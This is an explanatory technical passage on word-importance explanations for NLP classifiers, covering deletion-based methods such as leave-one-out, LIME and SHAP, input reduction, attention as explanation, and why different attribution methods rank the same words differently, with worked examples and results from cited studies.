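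SHAP adds words to an empty text in random order, keeping each in its original position. Suppose the logit is 0.4 for "comedy" and 1.9 for "best comedy". Adding "best" second, after "comedy", raises the logit by 1.5, while adding it last raises it by 0.8, its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value of "best" is its average contribution over all 40,320 orders of the eight words, and it comes last in an eighth of them. Kernel SHAP weights one-word texts as heavily as seven-word ones, whereas LIME, with the width used here, gives the one-word texts almost no weight.

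### The model's reaction to broken text

No reviewer would write "the year 's and most unpredictable comedy". The input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier never had to learn a sensible output for it. The fall of 0.8 therefore reflects both the removal of "best" and the effect of giving the model an ungrammatical sentence.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which would give the comma an importance score of 0.089. But replacing the comma with the word "a" gave a probability of 0.977, so nearly all of the comma's apparent importance came from the padding token.

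Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual statement of this problem too loose. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls after a word is removed, the removal is clearly the cause. They object that the training data did little to determine the model's output for the altered text, which depends instead on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

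They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. One training run might happen to give the mask a 0.5 probability of being positive, and another 0.8. A word that both models give a probability of 0.9 would then score 0.4 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. People who read a heat map expect it to reflect what the model learned from data, not such accidents.

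The method of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in two datasets and used the model's accuracy to gauge how unfamiliar the altered texts were to it. Accuracy was highest when they hid the tokens from the attention mechanism or replaced them with the mask token. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with vectors of zeros than with the mask token. Averaging over replacements from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Accuracy is a rough measure of unfamiliarity, however, because a language model that replaces half the words in a review may change the review's sentiment, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. For LIME, Bastings and colleagues got better results with the unknown-word token than with the mask token.

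Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that deleting one token lowered BERT's accuracy by only 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on natural language inference and 1.1 on questions about long passages. LIME's deletions, which removed half the tokens on average, lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Some of that loss is expected, since half the evidence is gone, but the problem is probably still much worse for LIME and SHAP than for leave-one-out. Accuracy can also fail to reflect smaller distortions, as in the comma example, where the predicted label never changed.

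### Words that depend on each other

Suppose a classifier gives these positive logits to the phrase "not bad" and its parts:

| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 1 − (−2) = 3 and "bad" a score of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The scores add up to 4.5, although the whole phrase raised the logit by only 1. "Bad" also looks like a word of praise, because deleting it leaves only "not" and lowers the logit. The measurement is correct, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how the classifier treats "bad" in general.

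The Shapley value averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" has an effect of −0.5 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, for an average of 1.25. "Bad" has an effect of −2 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, for an average of −0.25. The scores now add up to 1, so averaging removes the double counting. It also gives credit to both redundant words of praise in the earlier example, where leave-one-out gave zeros.

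However, a score of −0.25 makes "bad" look almost irrelevant, when it has a large effect in either order. The scores do not show the interaction, which is the part of the output that neither word produces alone:

$$f(\text{not bad})-f(\text{not})-f(\text{bad})+f(\text{empty})=1+0.5+2+0=3.5$$

The Shapley value splits the interaction between "not" and "bad", 3.5, equally between the two words, adding 1.75 to each word's effect on its own. "Not" therefore gets −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25, and "bad" gets −2 + 1.75 = −0.25. A list with one number per word cannot show that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

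LIME can produce either set of scores. Without a penalty, a fit that weights all four texts equally gives 1.25 and −0.25, while a fit with almost no weight on the empty text gives 3 and 1.5. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore determine whether "bad" counts for or against the positive class.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: completeness, a score of zero for any word missing from the input, and a guarantee that a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. This is a strong argument for Shapley values over other sums of one number per word, but it doesn't show that such a sum can describe negation.

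Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as the model's average output over the possible values of the missing words, given the words that remain. Their practical approximations assume that words are independent, which is false for language. Software for text often replaces the missing words with padding tokens instead. So although SHAP handles interactions between words better than leave-one-out, it runs the model on many more out-of-distribution texts.

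Developers can also delete "not" and "bad" together and report a joint score. This works when they already know which words belong together. Otherwise, they have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test in a 20-word text.

### Reducing a question to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the least important words instead of the most important. If the scores are right, the words that the prediction needs should survive. Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

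1. Score each word by how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls without it.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the shortened text again and repeat, stopping before the prediction changes.

They estimated the scores with gradient times input, which picked the same words as actual deletion. To find the shortest remnants, they used beam search, which pursues up to five alternative deletions at a time.

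The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), natural language inference (SNLI) and answering questions about an image (VQA). Feng and colleagues shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. The models were based on LSTMs and predated BERT.

*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) reports that SQuAD questions average 11.54 tokens. Input reduction cut them to an average of 2.27. The reduced inputs averaged 1.50 words for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. For example, the SNLI sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and the VQA question "What color is the flower?" to "flower?". Average confidence dropped slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to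 "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave the practice sites of two teams. The first word deleted was "Broncos", the only one that identified the team, yet the model still gave the correct answer and maintained its confidence. A leave-one-out heat map would not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the explanation, which accurately shows that the model neglects the word.

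Deleting a single unimportant word can also change how important the other words are, and a heat map of the full question doesn't show this. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one such deletion.

The researchers tested whether the remnants still carried meaning by giving crowd workers either the originals or the remnants of 200 correctly answered examples per task. They also asked workers to choose between a remnant and an equally short text made by deleting words at random. The table includes results for models they later fine-tuned to be less confident on remnants. All figures are percentages except SQuAD accuracy, which is an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers.

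| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, remnant | Same, after fine-tuning | Preferred remnant to random text | Same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 62.8 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9 | 56.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

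Before fine-tuning, the models gave the same answers on the shortened inputs as on the full ones. People did much worse on most of the shortened inputs and, except on VQA, hardly preferred them to random words.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. A calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence. Ordinary training rewards confident answers on real text but never trains the model to have low confidence on nonsense. Stopping training sooner would not help, because models from earlier stages behaved similarly. Nor would rescaling all of a model's probabilities afterwards, because rescaling cannot single out the nonsensical inputs. If confidence stays high after the evidence is gone, changes in confidence are a poor measure of evidence, which is a problem for any method based on deletion.

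Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on ordinary examples $(x,y)$ and remnants $\tilde x$ together, maximizing

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

In this formula, $f(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The entropy $H$ is largest when the model assigns every answer the same probability. After fine-tuning, the average remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA, while accuracy on full inputs barely changed. In one example, the remnant "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the remnants. The improvement is modest for SNLI, where two words are still too few for most people to judge from.

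### Newer models

Longpre and colleagues found the same behaviour in BERT and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. Across six question-answering datasets, the average remnant length ranged from 1.05 to 2.65 tokens. BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question in 85 per cent of SQuAD examples.

They doubt that calibration is the cause, because pretrained transformers are better calibrated than older models but their remnants were just as short. They also doubt that the models had learned quirks of one dataset. When they gave a model remnants produced by a model trained on a different dataset, its results were 46.6 per cent closer to those for full questions than with randomly shortened ones. They suggest that the remnants may carry useful signals that people can't read. However, datasets can share a weakness, and the most common remnant on SQuAD, at 40 per cent, was an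 empty question, which means the model could often find its answer from the paragraph alone.

Penalizing confidence on remnants also lowered F1 in their experiments, by only 0.2 points on the dataset used for training but by 2.7 points on average on other datasets.

Prompt compression offers related evidence about large language models. In *Prompt Minimization* (2026), Juston, Karim and colleagues had language models shorten 60 machine-written prompts, which averaged 128 words. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, the prompts shrank to between 4 and 25 per cent of their length on average, while an automatic measure rated the outputs as similar in meaning. However, the models were instructed to preserve the meaning when they rewrote the prompts, so the short versions may still be informative. The result shows that long prompts contain redundant words, but it does not show that these models are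 confident about nonsense. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) is closer to input reduction because it deletes words from questions in stages, but it chooses them by part of speech instead of importance. These two experiments leave it unclear whether large language models share the fault that Feng and colleagues found.

### Filling the gap with likely words

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing a word instead of deleting it. Their method, input marginalization, masks a word, has BERT estimate the probability of every possible replacement $v$, and averages the classifier's outputs:

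$$\bar f_i=\sum_v p_{\text{BERT}}(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x\text{ with }v\text{ at position }i)$$

Here $f$ is a probability, and the score is the difference in log-odds between $f(x)$ and $\bar f_i$. Suppose BERT proposes "best", "funniest" and "worst" for the gap in the film review, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier outputs 0.91, 0.90 and 0.20 for the resulting reviews. The weighted average, $\bar f_i$, is 0.765. In base-2 logarithms, the log-odds fall from 3.34 to 1.70, so "best" scores about 1.6.

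On film reviews, input marginalization gave words that annotators had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, while replacing words with padding gave them 0.175. A second test replaced the top-ranked words one by one and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a smaller area means a better ranking. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for the unknown-word token.

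Pham and colleagues objected that this test also replaces words with ones predicted by BERT, so it favours input marginalization, which does the same. When they deleted the top-ranked words instead, plain leave-one-out had the best score, at 0.424, and input marginalization the worst, at 0.473. In four further tests that avoid this bias, they found no evidence that input marginalization was better than leave-one-out.

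They also identified a flaw in input marginalization itself. In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The average $\bar f_i$ therefore consists almost entirely of the original output and can differ from it by at most 0.0003. "Hot" will score close to zero even if the classifier relies on it completely. The problem affects many words, because BERT's top suggestion across three datasets was the missing word itself 49 to 65 per cent of the time. Input marginalization measures what a word adds to its context, not whether the classifier uses it.

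Replacement worked somewhat better for LIME. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's top suggestions, its word rankings improved slightly but consistently in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-ranked words. The rankings did not agree better with the words people highlighted. The improvement fits the accuracy figures, since LIME's texts have far more gaps to repair.

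### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues change the model instead of the altered texts. They also train it on a copy of each example that has the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random, so that incomplete texts are no longer out-of-distribution.

This training raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between ways of removing words. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On a dataset of yes/no questions, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 52 points before the new training and 36 points after it. Some of the original drop was probably a reaction to strange text, although the training may also have made the model less dependent on any small set of words.

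The method doubles the number of training examples and is no longer strictly post-hoc, because it explains a retrained model rather than the one already in use. Some later models learn from masked inputs from the start. Unlike the fine-tuning of Feng and colleagues, which makes the model uncertain about every remnant, this method lets the model stay confident if the remaining words predict the label.

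### Sampling noise and the number of model calls

LIME and Kernel SHAP test only a random sample of the possible deletions, so a second run can produce a different heat map. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives little weight to texts that are far from the original. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular even though its explanations have been documented to vary between runs.

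*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much SHAP's explanations vary with the random seed. SHAP explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews five times, each time with a different seed. The table gives the average rank correlation between two runs, which is 1 for identical rankings, and the number of top-five words the runs shared.

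| Method | Rank correlation | Shared top-five words | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 texts | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 texts | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 texts | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 texts | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 word orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 altered texts, a common choice, two runs shared about one of their five most important words. Stability was much worse at 20 tokens than for very short inputs, and generally declined further with length. Yang and colleagues explain that a few words or phrases can determine the label, and a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal their effect. Also, 200 outputs are too few to determine all 300 scores for a 300-token review.

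The number of model calls needed for one explanation grows at very different rates depending on the method. The figures for input marginalization are based on an average of 791 replacements per token, the number Kim and colleagues needed after discarding very unlikely words.

| Method | 8 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 301 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 word orders | about 200 | about 7,500 |
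| Input marginalization | about 6,300 | about 237,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 256 | about 2 × 10^90 |

Kim and colleagues reduced the average to 33 replacements per token, and the scores still correlated at 0.993 with those from the full calculation. LIME and Kernel SHAP let the user fix the number of model calls, but a fixed number covers a smaller share of the possible deletions as texts get longer.

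Yang and colleagues avoid the repeated calls by training a second BERT model to predict Shapley values directly from the text. Training required about 5,000 texts with precomputed scores, and each new classifier needs its own second model. Once trained, the model explains a review in under 50 milliseconds and always gives the same ranking. However, the precomputed scores come from texts with padding tokens in place of the missing words, so the second model learns to reproduce any distortion the padding caused.

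## Why different methods rank the same words differently

A developer who explains the film review with several methods will usually get several rankings. Suppose three methods order its eight tokens like this, from the most important to the least:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | best | unpredictable | comedy | most | year | the | 's | and |
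| Method B | best | unpredictable | comedy | and | 's | the | year | most |
| Method C | comedy | best | unpredictable | most | year | the | 's | and |

Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that two rankings have in common. A and B have the same top three tokens, so their top-3 overlap is 1. They share three of their top five tokens, so their top-5 overlap is 0.6.

Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. It checks, for every pair of tokens, whether both rankings place the same token higher. If they agree on $C$ pairs and differ on $D$ pairs, then

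$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Eight tokens form 28 pairs. A and B differ on all ten pairs among the last five tokens and agree on the other 18, so tau is (18 − 10)/28, or 0.29. A and C differ only on the two pairs that set "comedy" against "best" and "unpredictable", so tau is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. A developer looking for a shortcut would care far more about the difference between A and C, because C puts "comedy" first. Tau doesn't reflect this because it gives the order of "the" and "and" as much weight as the order of "best" and "comedy".

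### How far the methods disagree

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured tau on DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a text in both directions. They used two datasets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and three of sentence pairs. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model from different random seeds and explained 500 texts per copy.

Their five attribution methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP using integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP using DeepLIFT. The researchers also ranked tokens by attention. They used the raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. The table gives the lowest and highest average tau across the five datasets.

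| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.003 to 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Attention and any other method | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |

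On DistilBERT, methods that compute their scores in similar ways agree moderately, and the others hardly agree at all. On the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agree much better, especially on single reviews, but attention's rankings still differ from theirs.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. The plain gradient and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61. A stricter measure, which counts a word only if both methods give it the same rank, stayed below 0.1 for most pairs. For comparison, two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02 on the strict measure and 0.25 on overlap.

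They also used pairwise rank agreement, the share $P$ of word pairs that two methods put in the same order. Without ties, it is equivalent to tau, since $\tau=2P-1$. A pairwise agreement of 64 per cent is the same result as the tau of 0.29 between A and B, though it may sound better.

### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their sign. One recalled a loan denial where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another treated it as a reason against. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

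In a separate study, about two dozen researchers and engineers looked at conflicting explanations of a model that predicts reoffending from seven features, and said which explanation they would rely on and why. In 86 per cent of responses, they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study used a table of seven columns so that people could follow it easily, but explanations of a 200-word review have far more room to conflict.

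### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace required attention weights to agree with other methods. They tested LSTM classifiers with one attention layer and found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, which correlated well with each other. They also replaced the weights for one text at a time, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. Such weights were easy to find, so Jain and Wallace concluded that the original ones could not faithfully explain the prediction.

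Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing, but not their experiment replacing the attention weights. The component that computes these weights is trained together with the rest of the model, and replacing the weights cut that link. The IMDB reviews in the data average 179 tokens, each with its own weight, so many combinations of weights are bound to give the same single output. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

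They argued that a fairer test needs a model that actually produces the alternative weights, so they trained one to match the original model's predictions on every text while distributing its attention differently. It succeeded on IMDB, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902, and the two sets of weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. The researchers then used each set of weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. Its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with the alternative weights.

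The original weights therefore pick out words that carry information about the label. This makes them useful, but it doesn't show that they describe how the LSTM used those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution when looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, some later researchers think that whether attention provides one depends heavily on the task.

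Neely and colleagues dispute a premise that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, that attention can be judged by its agreement with other methods. This test requires a method already known to be right. The other methods agree with one another on an LSTM but not on DistilBERT, where attention would have to match several conflicting rankings at once.

Two methods may agree closely because they share a fault. In the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched each other on BERT, but both often missed the planted token. In the earlier example of two redundant words of praise, gradient times input and leave-one-out agree perfectly, and both give each of the two words a score of zero.

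Neely and colleagues suggest checking instead whether an explanation fits human intuition for the task. This would replace one weak standard with another. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies because such a check measures plausibility.

### Methods that answer different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most disagreement comes from how methods measure an effect, and above all from their baselines. For example, a model might add two inputs, the first with a value of 1 and an average of 0, and the second with a value of 2 and an average of 2. The inputs score 1 and 2 against a baseline of zeros, but 1 and 0 against a baseline of averages, which reverses the ranking. Both results are correct, because the second input adds 2 to the output, which is also what it adds on average.

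To test the idea, Koenen and Wright simulated data tables in which they knew the effect of every column, and trained small networks on them. They correlated each column's scores with its true effects over 1,000 cases. Constant shifts don't change a correlation, so this removes much of the baseline's influence. With standard preprocessing, scores from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley approximations all correlated strongly with the true effects, even though these methods can rank the columns of a single case differently.

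Their results also include failures that no baseline explains. When the columns held continuous numbers, correlations for the plain gradient were scattered around zero, and gradient times input did only moderately well on nonlinear effects. On the separate question of which columns mattered, the plain gradient almost perfectly separated the ten that did from ten that did not for linear effects.

Much of this may not carry over to text. Words interact, unlike the simulated columns. Each column also had its own average, while explanations of text usually place the same baseline token at every position, and changing that token alters a ranking mainly when words interact. Neely and colleagues used the padding token for every method that needs a baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were therefore both meant to divide the same change in DistilBERT's output, yet their tau never exceeded 0.22.

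### Methods that give wrong answers

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate the same quantity, so a tau between 0.04 and 0.18 means that at least one of them estimates it poorly on DistilBERT. Deep-SHAP may well be the poor one, because DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, as attention does. But LSTMs also multiply activations, and with them the two methods agreed much better on film reviews, so multiplication cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

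Planted shortcuts give clearer evidence that methods can disagree because one of them is wrong, not only because they define importance differently. When one invented token decides the label, almost any sensible definition of importance should rank it first. On BERT, the gradient norm almost always ranked it first, but gradient times input often did not.

Sampling noise adds to the errors. Yang and colleagues found that two runs of Kernel SHAP can disagree sharply with each other, so no other method can be expected to agree closely with it.

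### Disagreement about words that hardly matter

Most words in a review have little effect on the label, and their order may be close to arbitrary. If two methods agree on the top $k$ of $n$ words and order the rest at random, the expected tau is

$$\mathbb E[\tau]=1-\frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two methods agree on the top three words, this gives a tau of 0.64 for the film review, 0.28 for a 20-word text and 0.03 for a 180-word text. Two methods could therefore agree on every word a reader looks at and still seem unrelated on IMDB. Neely and colleagues give an example from SST-2 in which nearly all the methods highlight "technically" but the average tau is 0.01.

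Methods still disagree when only their top words are compared, which avoids this problem. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, applied six methods to DistilBERT on natural language inference and kept the top four tokens from each. In one 13-token example about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same four, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one selection.

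Some of the disagreement follows grammatical patterns. Kamp and colleagues examined two-word phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient chose the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and gradient times input chose the determiner in 899 of those 1,951. Punctuation marks made up about a tenth of the top tokens for gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients in the study. The researchers suspect that such methods locate roughly the right place in the sentence but not the exact word.

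They therefore also compared spans, short phrases such as "the ships" or "are unloading", and counted a span as chosen if a method picked any token in it. For this comparison, they kept every token that scored above the text's average and above both its neighbours, so the number of tokens varied. On their scale, two methods score 0.5 if they chose nothing in common and 1 if they chose the same items. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Random choices scored 0.54 and 0.57, so the improvement with spans seemed real.

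However, those random choices imitate a fixed selection of four tokens, while the flexible rule selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, and selecting more tokens makes chance agreement more likely. Kamp and colleagues also ran a better-matched control, in which they shuffled each method's own scores. Agreement in this control averages 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans across the six methods. The methods' actual agreement is 0.03 higher in both cases, so spans no longer have an advantage. Methods differ in the kinds of word they favour, but grouping words into phrases does not reconcile them.

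Tau therefore overstates how much the methods disagree on long texts, and some of the remaining disagreement comes from different baselines or definitions of absence. For transformers, though, error in the methods themselves deserves more weight than Koenen and Wright give it. Tests with planted tokens show large errors under controlled conditions, and methods with the same target and baseline still disagree.

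### Averaging the methods

One response to this disagreement is to combine the rankings from several methods into one. Averaging helps when the methods estimate the same quantity with independent random errors, because those errors tend to cancel. It cannot remove errors that the methods share, and it mixes scores that measure different things.

In the earlier example, "best" and "unpredictable" were redundant words of praise, and "comedy" had a small effect of its own. Leave-one-out and gradient times input rank "comedy" first, with "best" and "unpredictable" tied behind it. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rank both words of praise above "comedy". The table gives each word's average rank for different sets of methods, and a lower number means a more important word.

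| Methods in the panel | "comedy" | "best" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, integrated gradients | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| Leave-one-out, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 2.33 | 1.83 |

An average ranking depends on which methods are included, and adding a near-duplicate of one method effectively counts that method twice. Averaging also loses what the individual methods measure. Leave-one-out, for example, measures how the model's output changes when a word is deleted, but an average rank has no interpretation that definite.

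### Training a model on which methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model so that its explanations conflict less. Training minimizes ordinary error and rewards agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\big[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\big]$$

In this formula, $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary error, $p$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement, and $\mu$ balances the two correlations.

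The experiments used three data tables, each with six or seven columns. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad also rose, from 56 to 79 per cent (a tau of 0.12 to 0.58), although the training used neither method. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On electricity data, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

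Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that consensus training might make the methods agree on uninformative scores, so they added columns of random numbers to the data. LIME ranked a random column in its top five for 11.8 per cent of electricity cases after normal training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training. By this test, the explanations had not become meaningless.

The trained networks became more nearly linear, which makes sense because in a linear model the slope at the input equals the average slope along any path. But linearity alone was not enough, since penalizing large weights made networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement.

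Applying this remedy to a model already in use requires retraining it, and an explanation of the retrained model does not explain the old one. The experiments also include no text. Training a language model this way would require computing integrated gradients for its training examples at every step, over hundreds of tokens instead of seven columns.

### Stating what a score measures

Sarpong and Commey leave the methods alone and ask researchers to report their choices. Their checklist of July 2026 has ten items. For the film review explained with integrated gradients, a completed version might look like this:

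| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The film classifier, logit of the positive class |
| Units and display | Eight tokens, signed scores summed over the embedding |
| Baseline | Mask token at every position |
| Meaning of absence | The mask's embedding replaces the word's |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, all words moving together |
| Guaranteed properties | Completeness, if the integral is accurate |
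| Approximation | 300 steps, with the remaining gap in the sum |
| Sanity checks | Whether scores change after randomizing the model's weights |
| Faithfulness or stability | Fall in probability after deleting the top words |
| Known failures | Blends of words that the model never met in training |

Such a record would have prevented the earlier confusions over the "mean" of a gradient and over whether a new path or the mask baseline improved the scores.

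Sarpong and Commey also propose a procedure for apparent conflicts. A researcher checks that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then compares their baselines and their definitions of absence. The researcher then reruns each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps.

They go further and argue that disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a way of altering inputs. Taken literally, this is too strict. If two methods match on all four points, their results should differ by little more than numerical error. Researchers can also compare very different methods fairly when they know the right answer, as they do with the planted tokens. Completing the checklist makes a score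 interpretable but doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

### Whether consensus is evidence of faithfulness

Kamp and colleagues defend the cautious use of agreement between methods as a proxy for faithfulness. Scientists trust a finding more when different instruments confirm it, so if most methods agree and one does not, the majority is more likely to be right. Kamp and colleagues therefore speculate that gradient times input and integrated gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study, since these often agreed with the others no better than shuffled scores did. The planted-token results on BERT also suggest that gradient times input is less faithful.

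The argument needs two assumptions. Suppose three methods choose between two candidates for the top word, independently of one another, and each is right with probability $q$. The majority is right with probability

$$q^2(3-2q)$$

The majority is right with probability 0.78 at $q=0.7$, which is better than any single method, but with probability only 0.35 at $q=0.4$, which is worse. Voting therefore helps only if the methods are right more often than not, and researchers have to establish that by other means.

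It is just as doubtful that the methods are independent, because integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP and gradient times input all use the same gradients, and LIME and SHAP both run the model on incomplete texts. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods correlate by design, which makes it hard to choose a representative set. They also found that the methods that agreed best with the others chose the same kinds of words as human annotators. If a model relied on a shortcut that people would never choose, most methods could agree on an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

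When one method disagrees with the others, a developer has a reason to investigate. Agreement among unrelated methods is mildly encouraging, but neither result can replace a direct test of faithfulness.

### The same pattern in training-data attribution

Methods that trace an output to training documents instead of input words disagree in much the same way. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, which score documents by loss gradients, the model's internal states, similarity between another model's embeddings, or shared words. Across models, methods resembled others in their own family far more than those outside it.

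Schoenegger and Roth also report that some gradient methods had almost no rank correlation with each other, although one method's scores could be used to predict which of two documents another would rank higher. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. This is puzzling, because the rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is just pairwise agreement on a different scale.

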